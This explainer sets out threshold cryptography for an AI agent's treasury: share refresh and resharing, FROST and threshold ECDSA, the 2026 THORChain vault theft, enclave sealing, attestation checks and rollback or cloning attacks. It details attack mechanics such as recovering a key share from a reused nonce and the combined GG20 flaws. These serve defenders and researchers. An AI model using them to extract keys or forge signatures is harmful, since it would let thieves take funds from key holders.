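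Standards offer limited help with splitting keys and renewing shares. *RFC 9591* (RFC Editor, 2024), which specifies FROST, leaves distributed key generation out of scope and describes only a trusted dealer, in an appendix. NIST (2026) included key generation in its first call for threshold schemes, but the call is meant to gather reference material for later recommendations. Teams were still presenting previews of their submissions in October 2026. Small organisations will have to rely on audited software for now.

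### Refreshing the shares

A thief who copied one share in March and two in June has enough to sign if all three lie on the same polynomial. Shamir pointed out that a dealer can prevent this by choosing a new polynomial with the same value at zero. In *Proactive secret sharing* (1995), Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues showed how shareholders can do this regularly without a dealer and without rebuilding the key.

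Each shareholder picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is zero and sends every other shareholder its value at the recipient's number. Everyone adds the numbers they receive to their old share and erases the old one. Suppose the five polynomials add up to 30x + 11x²:

| Shareholder | Old share | Added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 41 | 8 |
| 2 | 96 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 41 | 92 | 36 |
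| 4 | 93 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 58 | 37 | 95 |

The new shares lie on 42 + 47x + 16x², so the key is still 42. But the thief has 64 from shareholder 1 in March, and 36 and 95 from shareholders 3 and 5 in June. Interpolating them gives 14 × 64 + 23 × 36 + 61 × 95 = 7,519, which is 50 modulo 97 instead of 42. The thief can't correct the March share without knowing that the refresh added 41 to it.

A malicious shareholder could destroy the key by sending numbers from a polynomial with a nonzero constant term. Feldman's check prevents this if recipients leave out A₀, because the equation then holds only if the constant term is zero. To expose false complaints, Herzberg and colleagues let the accused publish the disputed number with proof that it is the one they sent encrypted. If the number passes the check, the others know the accuser lied.

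If a secret is kept for five years, refreshing its shares every week gives an attacker one week instead of five years to collect t of them. A refresh doesn't help on a machine the attacker still controls, because malicious code there will read the new share. Herzberg and colleagues therefore count a machine compromised during a refresh as compromised in both periods. The founders should reinstall a compromised machine before refreshing the shares.

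The guarantee also requires that fewer than half the machines be compromised in any period, even if a thief would need more than half to sign. If two of five machines are compromised, the three honest ones are enough to maintain a 3-of-5 key. If three are compromised, a 4-of-5 key is still secret, but the two honest machines can't maintain it on their own.

Shareholders can restore a lost share in a similar way. If machine 4 fails, the others disguise their shares by adding random polynomials that are zero at x = 4, then send the results to its replacement. The replacement interpolates these at x = 4 to recover the lost share, and learns nothing about the other shares. Without this step, failures would eventually leave fewer than t shares.

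### Changing the shareholders

Refreshing keeps the same shareholders, so to replace some of them, or to change t or n, the group reshares the key. At least t old shareholders each treat their own share as a secret and split it among the new group, using Feldman's check. Each new shareholder multiplies each piece by its sender's Lagrange weight and adds the results. The new shares lie on a new polynomial whose value at zero is still the key.

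The old shares also still lie on the old polynomial, so any three of them are enough to recover the key. In the layout described earlier, one company operates three of the treasury's five machines. If the founders reshare the key to five new operators and the company keeps its three old shares, it can still recover the key a year later. To prevent this, at least n − t + 1 of the old shares, three here, must be completely destroyed. Shamir noted that a departing executive's share is gone only when it is inaccessible "even to himself". Cloud servers make backups and snapshots automatically, so a company may still have a copy after deleting the file. Resharing is therefore fine for replacing one or two operators, but it can't remove a party that once had three shares.

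Erasing old shares too early is also dangerous. In *Attacking Threshold Wallets*, Aumasson and Shlomovits (2021) found a resharing flaw that let one participant send valid pieces to some members and invalid ones to the rest. Members with valid pieces overwrote their old shares, while the others kept theirs. If neither group had t matching shares, the money could no longer be moved. The developers added a final round in which nobody saves a new share until every new member has confirmed success.

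Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING’s Threshold ECDSA Library* (2021) shows how that round can fail. Four shareholders, A to D, hold a key that needs three shares to sign, and they admit a fifth, E. At the end, E confirms success to A and B but reports failure to C and D. A and B switch to their new shares and delete the old ones, while C and D go back to their old shares. Neither pair can sign alone, but A and B can sign with E, who can demand a ransom. Preventing this requires a broadcast channel that delivers the same message to everyone, which a peer-to-peer network doesn't provide automatically.

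Renewing shares is harder when some machines are sometimes switched off, because they may miss a refresh. *Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices*, by Kondi, Magri and colleagues, describes a way for offline members to catch up later and formalises a requirement called unanimous erasure. A shareholder shouldn't delete an old share while the others may still depend on it, but keeping it longer gives a thief more time to copy it.

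### Replacing the key

If a thief may have had t shares from the same period, the owner needs a new key, because refreshing and resharing both preserve the same key. After the disclosure of a threshold-wallet flaw that could have exposed keys, nobody could know whether attackers had already used it. Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, therefore recommended generating new keys and moving the funds to new wallets. The treasury also needs a new key if a founder originally created its current one on a laptop.

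A new signing key comes with a new public key, which gives the agent a new public identity. Contributors who check the treasury's payment notices against the old public key will reject the new ones, and on many blockchains the money has to move to a new address. Refreshing the shares avoids these problems, so it is suitable for routine use.

*Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) separates rotating a key's shares from replacing the key. It describes a system for running programs in enclaves, with a service that derives each program's keys from one root key. Operators can rotate the root key's shares without affecting the programs. When they replace the root key itself, the old and new keys are both valid for a while so that programs can re-encrypt their data, and the service then destroys the old key. This overlap is reasonable for stored data but dangerous for a stolen signing key, because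 the thief can go on signing until recipients stop accepting the old key.

A smart contract or public registry can preserve the agent's identity by recording its current public key. Dstack, for instance, registers its root public key in a contract. A smart-contract wallet could also hold the treasury's money, so the founders could change the authorised key without moving the funds.

The registry then needs a rule about who may change the entry. If a signature from the old key is enough, a thief who has that key can register a successor first. Herzberg and colleagues faced a similar problem with the keys that servers use to authenticate their messages to each other. Each server signs its new public key with its old private key. If a thief does the same, everyone sees two conflicting announcements, which show that someone has compromised the server but not which key is genuine. A human administrator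 then has to restart the server and install its new public key on the others. The treasury's founders need an equivalent, such as separate keys of their own that can update the registry but can't spend the money. Whoever controls enough of those keys can choose the agent's next signing key, so the founders have to distribute them as carefully as the shares.

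## Signing without putting the key back together

Shamir's cheque-signing machine holds the whole key in memory every time it signs, so an agent that makes fifty payments a night this way would give a thief fifty chances to copy it. If the same one of the treasury's five machines always rebuilt the key, a thief would need to break into only that machine. With a 5% chance of a break-in at each machine, the risk of theft would be 5%, compared with 0.12% for a 3-of-5 key that is never rebuilt. If the machines took turns rebuilding the key, a thief could break into any of the five and wait for its turn, so the risk would rise to 22.6%, the same as keeping a full copy on every machine.

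With a threshold signature, no machine ever rebuilds the key. Three shareholders each compute a partial result from the message and their own share, and the results combine into one ordinary signature. How hard this is depends on the signature scheme.

### FROST, round by round

Schnorr signatures are fairly easy to split. To sign alone, the holder of a key x draws a secret random number k, called a nonce because it may serve only once, and computes R = g^k. As with Feldman's commitments, nobody can feasibly work back from g^k to k. Hashing R, the public key and the message together gives a number c, the challenge. The signer then computes

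z = k + c × x

The signature consists of R and z, and it is valid if g^z equals R × (public key)^c.

The formula only adds numbers and multiplies by c, a value everyone knows. If each signer holds two numbers, one from a set that adds up to k and one from a set that adds up to x, it can compute its own part of z, and the parts add up to z. Shamir's shares fit this pattern once each signer multiplies its share by its Lagrange weight.

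FROST is a protocol for doing this safely. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591; Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) describes it with a coordinator, a machine that picks at least t signers, passes messages between them and adds up their results. The first step below is round one, and the next three are round two.

1. Each signer draws two secret nonces, a hiding nonce d and a binding nonce e, and sends the coordinator the commitments g^d and g^e.
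2. The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments. Each signer hashes these with the public key and a participant's number to get that participant's binding factor, ρ.
3. Each signer multiplies together everyone's g^d × (g^e)^ρ to get R, then hashes R, the public key and the message to get the challenge c.
4. Each signer returns a partial signature, d + ρ × e + c × (weight × share), and deletes its nonces.
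5. The coordinator adds up the partial signatures to get z, and checks the finished signature before publishing it.

Suppose shareholders 1, 3 and 5 sign a payment with the toy key, 42 modulo 97, and the challenge is 7. This example uses small invented numbers for the nonces and binding factors.

| Shareholder | Hiding nonce | Binding nonce | Binding factor | Combined nonce | Weight × share | Partial signature |
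|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 23 | 89 |
| 3 | 31 | 8 | 2 | 47 | 70 | 52 |
| 5 | 78 | 40 | 4 | 44 | 46 | 75 |
| Total modulo 97 | | | | 19 | 42 | 22 |

R is 16¹⁹ modulo 389, which is 193, so the signature is the pair (193, 22). A recipient who knows only the public key, 25, checks that 16²² and 193 × 25⁷ both equal 80 modulo 389, and accepts the payment. The "weight × share" column adds up to the signing key, but no machine ever computes that sum, because each signer sends only its partial signature, in which the nonces mask the share.

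The coordinator never receives a secret, so even if it conspired with two shareholders, it couldn't forge a signature with a 3-of-5 key. However, it can refuse to work, as can any signer, and one malformed partial signature can spoil the result. The coordinator can find who sent it by checking each partial signature against that shareholder's public value, g^share, and then try again with a different signer. Connolly and colleagues leave it to the application to detect signers who don't respond. For those who need signing to succeed despite signers who try to disrupt it, they mention ROAST, a protocol that runs on top of FROST.

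### Why the nonces need so much care

A nonce can hide a share only once. Suppose shareholder 1 used the combined nonce 25 for two payments, with challenges of 7 and 12. Its partial signatures would be 89 and 10. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the nonce and leaves 79, which equals the difference between the challenges, −5, times 23, modulo 97. Anyone who saw both signatures could recover 23, divide it by shareholder 1's public weight of 14, modulo 97, and get its share, 64.

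In FROST, the binding factor changes with the message, so the combined nonce changes even if a signer reuses the nonces d and e. This only delays the leak of the signer's key share, because three partial signatures made with the same d and e give three equations in the three unknowns d, e and the share.

Ordinary Ed25519, a common Schnorr-type signature scheme, avoids reusing a nonce by deriving it from the key and the message. Connolly and colleagues warn that doing this in a threshold scheme would expose the key. A dishonest signer could request a signature on the same message twice and change its own commitment the second time, so the honest signers would repeat their nonces with a different challenge. FROST signers therefore need fresh random numbers for every signature. Backups also need care, because a server restored from an old snapshot may load a nonce it has already used.

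The binding factor protects signers who handle several requests at once. Without it, R would be the product of one plain commitment per signer. A dishonest signer could open many signing sessions, wait for the honest commitments, and then choose its own so that the honest partial signatures on harmless messages add up to a valid signature on a message no honest signer had seen. Komlo and Goldberg (2020) noted in *FROST* that earlier Schnorr schemes either took at least three rounds or had to limit how many signatures they made in parallel. With binding factors, changing one commitment or one word of the message changes every signer's factor, so partial signatures from different sessions no longer combine. An agent that trades on several markets at once can then sign its orders in parallel.

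### Why ECDSA is harder

Many recipients don't accept Schnorr signatures. Ordinary Ethereum accounts and many Bitcoin addresses use ECDSA, in which the signer computes

s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × x)

Here h is the digest of the message, r is a number derived from g^k, and k⁻¹ is the inverse of the nonce k, so multiplying the two gives 1.

The inverse is the difficult step, because the inverses of the pieces don't add up to the inverse of the whole. Suppose 5 is split into 2 and 3. Modulo 97, the inverses of 2 and 3 are 49 and 65, which add up to 17, but the inverse of 5 is 39.

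The usual solution is to mask k with a second random number, m, which the signers also generate in pieces. They jointly compute k × m and publish it, which reveals nothing about k as long as m is secret. Each signer can then invert the published product and multiply the inverse by its piece of m to get a piece of k⁻¹. The signers then need k⁻¹ × x, which is again a product of two numbers that exist only in pieces.

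With three signers, a product like (a₁ + a₂ + a₃) × (b₁ + b₂ + b₃) has nine terms. Each signer can compute one of them alone, but each of the other six combines secrets from two signers. With twelve signers, 132 terms combine secrets this way. For each of these terms, the two signers have to produce two numbers that add up to it, without showing each other their secrets. The main families of threshold ECDSA do this in different ways.

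Rosario Gennaro and Steven Goldfeder's GG18 (2018) and GG20 (2020) use Paillier encryption, which allows some arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Suppose A has 6 and B has 9. A encrypts the 6 and sends it to B, who can't read it but can multiply it by 9 and add a random mask, say 20. A decrypts the result and gets 74. B keeps −20, so their two numbers add up to 54, which is 6 × 9. This is safe only if A's Paillier key is well formed, A's number is in the permitted range and B's mask is large enough, so the signers must prove this to each other. CGGMP21, a successor from a team that included Gennaro and Goldfeder, keeps Paillier encryption but has stricter proofs.

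DKLs, named after Doerner, Kondi, Lee and shelat, uses oblivious transfer instead. B offers two numbers, and A receives one without learning the other or revealing to B which one it took. To multiply 6 by 9, A writes 6 in binary as 110 and the two run one transfer for each digit, with B adding a new random number each time.

| A's digit | B's offer for 0 | B's offer for 1 | A receives |
|---|---|---|---|
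| 0 (ones) | 5 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 5 |
| 1 (twos) | 11 | 11 + 18 = 29 | 29 |
| 1 (fours) | 2 | 2 + 36 = 38 | 38 |

A's numbers add up to 72, and B's random numbers add up to 18. B keeps −18, so the total is again 54. Bitcoin and Ethereum keys have about 256 binary digits, so DKLs has to send a lot of data, but it needs no Paillier keys and no proofs about them.

### Threshold BLS and on-chain multi-signatures

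BLS signatures are even easier to split than Schnorr signatures because they have no nonce. The signer hashes the message to a point on an elliptic curve and raises it to the power of the key. In the threshold version, each shareholder raises the same point to the power of its share, and anyone can combine t of the results using Lagrange weights. Each shareholder sends one message and doesn't need to know who else is signing. Bellare, Crites and colleagues treat BLS and FROST as the representative non-interactive threshold schemes, in which signers barely have to communicate. The drawback for the treasury is that ordinary Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts don't accept BLS signatures.

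A blockchain can also enforce a 3-of-5 rule itself. In an on-chain multi-signature, each of the five shareholders has a separate, complete key, and the chain or a smart-contract wallet releases money only after three of them have signed. On Bitcoin, a traditional 3-of-5 payment includes three signatures of about 72 bytes and five public keys of 33 bytes, or about 381 bytes. A threshold Schnorr signature takes 64 bytes, however many shareholders produced it, and is cheaper because fees depend on size. With a smart-contract wallet, each signature check also adds to the fee.

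The extra data shows which three keys approved each payment, so after a theft the founders would know which shareholders to investigate. A threshold signature looks like one made by a single signer, so outsiders can't tell that the key is shared or which shareholders took part. This makes it harder for a thief to work out how many machines to attack, but after a theft it also hides which shares were used. The coordinator can record who signed each payment, but a thief who has stolen three shares would sign without it.

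Removing a shareholder is also simpler with a smart-contract wallet. The founders remove a key from the wallet's list, and it can no longer approve anything. With a threshold key, old shares can still sign together as long as copies of any three survive.

A treasury with all its money on one blockchain is therefore probably better off with a multi-signature wallet. Its signers can use ordinary signing software, and they don't need a joint protocol in which one of them could cheat the others. Threshold signatures make more sense when the agent has accounts on several chains with different rules. They also suit the treasury's payment notices, because readers of those expect one signature under one public key.

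### How long joint signing takes

In *RSS*, Rezabek, Glas and colleagues (2026) ran GG20, FROST and threshold BLS inside enclaves built on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, processor features that protect the memory of a whole virtual machine. They tested local machines and Google Cloud with up to 40 participants. With 40, generating a key took seconds and signing took tens of milliseconds. Threshold BLS was about twice as slow as FROST. The choice of protocol and the layout of the machines affected delay much more than the enclaves did.

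The arithmetic is only a small part of this. In *Multilayer Environment and Toolchain for Holistic NetwOrk Design and Analysis* (2023), generating a 2-of-3 FROST key took about 2 milliseconds and signing with it about 0.5, excluding network traffic. Distance between the shareholders would add more time. The 40 participants in the RSS study ran on only four hosts, so some of their messages never left the machine. A message and its reply can take 200 milliseconds between continents, so FROST's two rounds might take close to half a second. Contributors waiting for a payment wouldn't notice. A trading agent could save one round by exchanging commitments in advance, since they don't depend on the message being signed.

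Four hosts also provide at most four failure domains, so Rezabek and colleagues measured the speed of a 40-member group but didn't test the independence of its members. They didn't test the whole process of checking an enclave's attestation before giving it a share. They also left out protection against rollback, in which a host returns an enclave's stored data to an earlier state. This is especially dangerous for FROST because the earlier data may include a nonce that has already been used. They assumed that all participants follow the protocol, but an attacker who joins the group may send malformed messages or make signatures fail on purpose.

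### THORChain: one shareholder was enough

On 15 May 2026, a thief took about $10.7 million from one of the five vaults of THORChain, the cross-chain exchange that was still using GG20. An 18-member vault needs 12 signers, and the thief controlled one. According to THORChain's first report on the theft, the thief's node had joined two days earlier with a deposit of about 635,000 RUNE, the exchange's own token. The network then assigned the node to a vault at random.

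In its second report, THORChain (2026) traced the theft to three weaknesses in how its copy of a Binance signing library used Paillier encryption. First, the software didn't fully check whether a newcomer's Paillier key was well formed. Second, the proof that a signer's encrypted number was in the permitted range wasn't firmly tied to that number. Third, the random value meant to mask the other signer's secret was too small to hide it completely. Together, these weaknesses leaked a little information about another member's share to the thief's node each time the two began a signature. The node then made the signing fail so the members would retry. After 864 failures, the thief had enough to rebuild the vault's key and sign alone.

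Machines on such a network go offline all the time, so no single failure looked suspicious, and the thief accepted the small penalties. One node caused far more than its share of the failures, but nobody was tracking failures for each node. THORChain's nodes also simulate each payment before signing it and refuse to sign if it would leave the vault short. The thief didn't need their signatures, so this check didn't apply. Another automatic check detected the missing money within minutes and began halting trading, but by then the thief had emptied the vault. Solana and other chains with Schnorr-type signatures were safe, because signing for them doesn't use Paillier encryption.

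An attacker who knew about these flaws needed only one of the 18 shares instead of 12. Spreading the other 17 shareholders across more providers or countries wouldn't have helped. The rule for placing shares assumes that a party with fewer than t of them learns nothing about the rest, which is true only if the protocol code is correct. THORChain replaces its vault keys about every three days, but the thief finished before the next replacement.

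Researchers had published the weakness involving malformed keys in 2023. By itself, it gave an attacker about a 1 in 131,000 chance of learning anything from a signing session, so THORChain considered it low-risk. By 2024, Binance had fixed all three weaknesses in its own library as separate minor problems, but THORChain's copy was older. In late 2025, THORChain's security team checked the published attacks again and concluded that they didn't work against its version. Combining the three made a leak certain, but nobody had published that combination, and several audits had missed it. Six weeks before the theft, the project had also paused its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, because it was getting so many poor AI-generated reports.

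zkSecurity's *Announcing mpcsec.org* (2026) cites this theft as an example of how a theoretically sound scheme can fail in implementation. It introduces a shared public catalogue of mistakes that programmers keep making in joint protocols. Anyone choosing a threshold library could use such a catalogue as a list of questions for its developers.

### Whether to patch GG20 or replace it

THORChain had picked DKLs to replace GG20 before the theft. It hadn't switched because standard DKLs software couldn't identify which node had made a signature fail, and a network that admits strangers needs this information to punish saboteurs. In November 2025, THORChain hired Silence Labs to add the feature, with delivery due in the first half of 2026. After the theft, the developers leaned towards staying with GG20 for a while because this was the quickest way to make the network stable again. They have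 since fixed all three weaknesses, though fixing any one of them would have stopped this attack. In a third report, published in August, THORChain (2026) acknowledged that the extra hardening was delaying its plans to change schemes, because any change to cryptographic code carries its own risk and needs thorough testing, but argued that the work was worth the delay in the current security climate.

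*One bad node* (Peterson, 2026) collected critics' views a few days after the theft. The creators of GG18 and GG20 now direct developers to CGGMP21. The cryptographer Arik Galansky published a list of schemes and libraries that "should not be in production right now", which includes GG18 and GG20. Taylor Monahan, a wallet-security specialist, thinks nobody should use any threshold ECDSA in live systems. Peterson considers the consensus among researchers narrower than Monahan's view. They are still debating whether any version is robust enough for a network that lets anybody with a large enough deposit hold a key share.

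THORChain's argument is reasonable for the weeks after the theft, when a rushed move to new code could have introduced new flaws. It is much less convincing for the years before, because two of the three fixes had been public since August 2023. The project had left them out because each flaw seemed harmless alone, but in this kind of protocol one step often relies on the checks in another. Even a small flaw in a proof is therefore worth fixing before anyone demonstrates an attack.

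The treasury's founders choose their own shareholders, so a stranger can't join as one did at THORChain. But an intruder who takes over one of the five machines gets the same position inside the protocol. The founders should count failed signatures for each shareholder and stop signing if one shareholder fails unusually often. THORChain has begun to add this kind of monitoring and is exploring vaults that require two signatures under keys from different schemes, so a thief would have to break both. For the treasury, that would mean a 2-of-2 multi-signature wallet in which each key is a 3-of-5 threshold key.

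### What the founders can use now

Founders starting from scratch have no reason to choose GG20. If the recipient accepts Ed25519 or another Schnorr-type signature, FROST is the simplest option because it needs neither Paillier encryption nor oblivious transfer. For ECDSA, they can choose CGGMP21 or the 2023 version of DKLs, which fixes weaknesses in earlier versions. They also need a maintained library. Galansky's list includes abandoned libraries from ZenGo, Unbound and Coinbase, whose users can't expect a fix when researchers publish a new attack. Simpler mathematics doesn't guarantee correct software, as the missing check in FROST's reference code showed.

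*Adaptively Secure Partially Non-Interactive Threshold Schnorr Signatures in the AGM* (Bacho, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls FROST the state of the art among two-round threshold Schnorr schemes and notes that it is already used in practice. However, RFC 9591 is an informational document from a research group and states that it "is not a standard".

FROST's older security proofs assume that the attacker picks which shareholders to compromise before the protocol starts, but real attackers choose as they go. *A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) showed that nobody can prove FROST fully secure against such an attacker without either modifying it or assuming that a particular search problem is hard. *On the Adaptive Security of FROST* (Crites, Katz and colleagues, 2025) then gave a proof that relies on a closely related problem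 being hard. According to a NIST summary, the paper didn't need this assumption for "half adaptive" security, which roughly means security against an attacker who compromises half as many shareholders. *Fully Adaptive FROST with Identifiable Aborts from AOMDL* (Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues, 2025) modified FROST so that the full proof doesn't need the assumption either.

For a small group, the gap hardly matters. An attacker who can compromise two of the treasury's five shareholders has only ten pairs to choose from. A security proof can rely on a guess of the pair made in advance, which is right one time in ten, so waiting to choose whom to compromise makes the attacker at most ten times more likely to succeed. With 99 of 150 shareholders, there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible groups, so the same argument gives no useful limit. Large networks therefore have more reason to follow this research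 than the founders do.

By mid-October 2026, NIST had received 60 previews, or plans for later submissions, in response to its call for threshold schemes. They include FROST, DKLs and at least six other entries for threshold ECDSA. Threshold BLS is in a separate class for schemes that NIST doesn't specify. Full submissions will need a technical specification, an open-source implementation, performance measurements and notes on patents, but NIST was waiting until after the October talks to confirm the deadlines. Public analysis will follow, leading to a report that NIST says may include recommendations for future processes, so an approved threshold scheme is probably years away.

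At least three of the previews split keys for ML-DSA, a NIST signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers. FROST, threshold ECDSA and BLS lack this protection. An attacker with a powerful enough quantum computer could calculate the treasury's signing key from its public key without needing any of the shares.

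## Sealing a key to the code inside an enclave

With joint signing, the treasury's key is never in one place, but each share still sits in the memory of a rented machine, where the host could copy it. An enclave should prevent this. It also lets the founders tie a share to one program, so that nobody can read the share by running a different program on the same machine.

### What an enclave isolates

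*Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes how Intel's TDX protects a whole virtual machine. The machine's data are readable only inside the processor, which encrypts them with a key only it holds before writing them to main memory, and can detect tampering when it loads them back. The hypervisor, the host's program for running virtual machines, can start the protected machine but can't read its memory. Intel's older SGX does much the same for a single process, leaving the operating system outside the protected area.

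Disks and network cards are also outside, so the program has to encrypt whatever it stores or sends.

An enclave does not protect against flaws in its own code. If Chainflip's validators had run their faulty networking library in the same enclave as their shares, the attacker's code would have run there too. The founders should therefore put as little software as possible next to a share. This favours a small SGX process over a virtual machine with a full operating system, although ordinary software is easier to move into a virtual machine.

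### How the registers record what started

In SGX, the measurement is a single hash called MRENCLAVE. It covers the program's code and initial data, the position of each memory page, and the page's security settings. A virtual machine starts in stages, so TDX has five registers. Zhou and colleagues use them as follows in their dstack system:

| Register | What it measures | What records it |
|---|---|---|
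| MRTD | The virtual firmware, which runs first | Intel's TDX module, before the machine starts |
| RTMR0 | The virtual hardware: processors, memory and devices | The firmware |
| RTMR1 | The Linux kernel | The firmware |
| RTMR2 | The root filesystem, with the system's libraries and tools | A small startup system that the kernel loads |
| RTMR3 | The application and the key service it uses | Software in the root filesystem |

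MRTD can't change once the machine is running. The other four start at zero, and software can add to them but can't overwrite them:

new value = SHA-384(old value followed by the new measurement)

To check a register, a verifier repeats the hashing from the log of individual measurements and compares the result with the register's value. The two will differ if anyone has removed, altered or reordered an entry in the log.

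Suppose a thief replaces the kernel with one that copies shares. The firmware records the kernel's hash in RTMR1 before starting it, and the malicious kernel can't remove that hash once it runs. The thief could also replace the firmware with a version that records a false hash, but then MRTD would not match the expected value.

Cheng and colleagues list RTMR3 as reserved, so using it for the application is a dstack convention. A verifier therefore needs to know which system filled the registers as well as which values to expect. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of dstack in which several programs share one virtual machine. Recording every program start in RTMR3 would make its log grow without limit, so this version stops adding to RTMR3 after setup. It puts each program's identity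 in the report data, a 64-byte field that software fills in when it requests an attestation.

All of this covers only what the machine loaded, so obeying a poisoned email doesn't change an agent's measurement.

### Sealing to the code or to the developer

An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so it has to store its key share encrypted on disk and decrypt it after a restart. SGX lets it do this without storing the decryption key anywhere. Each processor has secrets set in its fuses during manufacturing, including one that Intel (2016) says it doesn't know. When an enclave requests a sealing key, the processor derives it from this secret and one of the enclave's two identities, either MRENCLAVE, a hash of its exact code, or MRSIGNER, a hash of the public key of the developer who signed it. The same chip and identity always give the same key, so the enclave can derive it again after a restart.

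| | Sealed to MRENCLAVE | Sealed to MRSIGNER |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that can open the data, on the same chip | Only the identical program | Other programs signed by the same developer |
| After a software update | The new version can't read the old data | The new version can read it |
| Who could get the share out | Anyone who finds an exploitable flaw in that program | Also the developer, or a thief with the developer's code-signing key |

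The simpler of the two sealing functions in Intel's development kit uses MRSIGNER by default. This is convenient for ordinary software but greatly weakens the protection of an agent's key, because the developer can ship a new version that prints the share. If one developer signs the software for all five of the treasury's machines, a compromise of that developer's code-signing key can expose all five shares.

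Sealing to MRENCLAVE removes that power but makes the share unreadable after every update, including an urgent security patch. With a threshold key, the founders can update one machine at a time and have the others restore its share, if the software on those machines accepts the new measurement. An agent with its whole key in one enclave can't do this, so its old version would need a function that passes the key to an approved successor. Whoever approves successors could then get the key.

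SGX also has a safeguard for updates, which *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes. Developers can give each version of an enclave a security version number, and the enclave can request sealing keys only for its own number and lower ones. If a patch for a flaw raises the number from 3 to 4, the new version can open the old data and reseal them under 4, where the flawed version can't read them.

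The flawed version can still open the old file, so a host that kept a copy of the file can reinstall that version and use its flaw to extract the share. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) calls this attack software rollback. The file opens only on its original chip, but a provider with two of the treasury's machines could get two old shares this way. The founders should refresh the shares after such a patch, so that those two can't be combined with a newer one.

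### Releasing a key after attestation

A share has to reach the enclave before the enclave can seal it. The developer can't include it in the program, because the host could read it in the program file. Suppose machine 4 has died and the other shareholders are restoring its share on a new machine. Before sending anything secret, each of them acts as a verifier:

1. The verifier sends the new enclave a fresh random number.
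2. The enclave creates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in its memory. It hashes the public key together with the random number and puts the result in the report data.
3. The processor adds the measurements and the patch level. A special Intel enclave on the same machine, the quoting enclave, signs the result, which is then called a quote.
4. The verifier checks the quote.
5. The verifier encrypts its message with the temporary public key, so only the new enclave can read it.

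*CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "sealing" for this exchange when the recipient is a protected virtual machine. Its version of the attestation takes about 188 milliseconds.

Intel provides the means to check that a quote comes from a genuine Intel machine. Customers have to judge its contents themselves, as *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) points out. Each check blocks a different attack:

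| Check | What an attacker could do if the verifier skipped it |
|---|---|
| The signatures lead back to the hardware maker, and no key in the chain is revoked | Forge a quote on an ordinary computer and read the secret there |
| The measurements match an approved program | Run a program in a genuine enclave that prints the secret |
| The patch level is current | Run the approved program on a processor with a known flaw and extract the secret |
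| The report data match the public key | Forward an honest enclave's quote with the attacker's own public key, then decrypt the secret |
| The random number is the one just sent | Reuse an old quote whose temporary private key has since leaked |

The public-key check is easy to miss because the quote is genuine and every other check can pass. Fortanix, which makes enclave software, warns about this in its documentation.

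Verifiers can be stricter about patches than Intel. In a reply to Zhou and Yin's *Early Thoughts on Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, a developer from the Oasis blockchain network wrote that Oasis policies can require a patch before Intel does so by default. Oasis had also recently blocked some processor models after a researcher disclosed that their fuse keys had been compromised. Under a strict policy, a machine waiting for its host to install a patch can't receive a share of the treasury key, and if three machines are waiting at once, the agent can't sign.

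Whoever sets the list of approved measurements decides which programs can receive the key. Larger systems give this job to a key service.

### A sealed key dies with its chip

Only the original processor can derive an SGX sealing key again. If an agent has sealed its only copy of its signing key and the processor fails, the file can't be decrypted, and the agent loses its money and its public identity. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) notes that enclaves also can't open their sealed data after a cloud provider moves their virtual machine to another server.

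The machine's owner can also lock the data on purpose. Anati and colleagues describe a value called OwnerEpoch that goes into every sealing key. Changing it makes all the sealed data unreadable until the owner changes it back, so an owner can lend or sell a machine without exposing old secrets. If a chip dies or an owner locks a machine, the treasury loses access to one share, which can be restored from the others as long as at least three are left.

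### Replaying an old state

Suppose each of the treasury's enclaves signs at most $10,000 of payments a day and seals a running total to disk. A dishonest host could copy the sealed file in the morning, when the total is zero, wait for the agent to spend its limit, and then restart the enclave with the morning's file. The file is genuine, so it decrypts and passes the integrity check, and the enclave will sign another $10,000. This is called a rollback attack, and it works without the host ever learning the key.

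Rollback also weakens the majority rule, which relies on at least one shareholder refusing to sign contradictory notices. *Chimera* (2026) points out that a machine can vote, return to its earlier state and vote again. An honest shareholder that loses the record of its first signature this way can sign a contradictory notice, just as a dishonest one could.

The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number stored outside the sealed file that can only go up. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a scheme that needs few counter updates. Suppose the counter and the version number in the sealed file are both 8. The enclave starts only if they match, then immediately raises the counter to 9. When it shuts down properly, it saves the file as version 9. If the host later supplies version 7 or 8, the enclave won't start because the numbers don't match.

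After a crash, the file is still at 8 while the counter is at 9. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) warns that an enclave can't always distinguish a crash from an attack. An administrator who could override the check could also roll the enclave back. The treasury's founders can avoid this by treating the share as lost and restoring it from the other machines.

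A counter that the host can't reset is harder to find. Sommer and colleagues report that SGX's hardware counters take 60 to 250 milliseconds per update and wear out within days, and that protected virtual machines have none. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) reports that cloud customers can't use the SGX counters either. Something outside the machine therefore has to keep the count. The other four shareholders could do this for the treasury, or the enclaves could record the count on a blockchain. *It Takes Two to #MeToo* (Harnik, Ta-Shma and Tsfadia, 2018) uses a shared ledger this way for a group of enclaves whose common key no administrator knows.

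Counters don't always stop a host from running two copies of an enclave at once. On one machine, every copy of an SGX program can open the same sealed data, so two copies could each approve $10,000 a day. Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 vulnerable to cloning attacks, including three that already used counters to prevent rollback. Raising the counter at every start prevents two copies from running at once, because the second copy finds the counter ahead of the file and exits.

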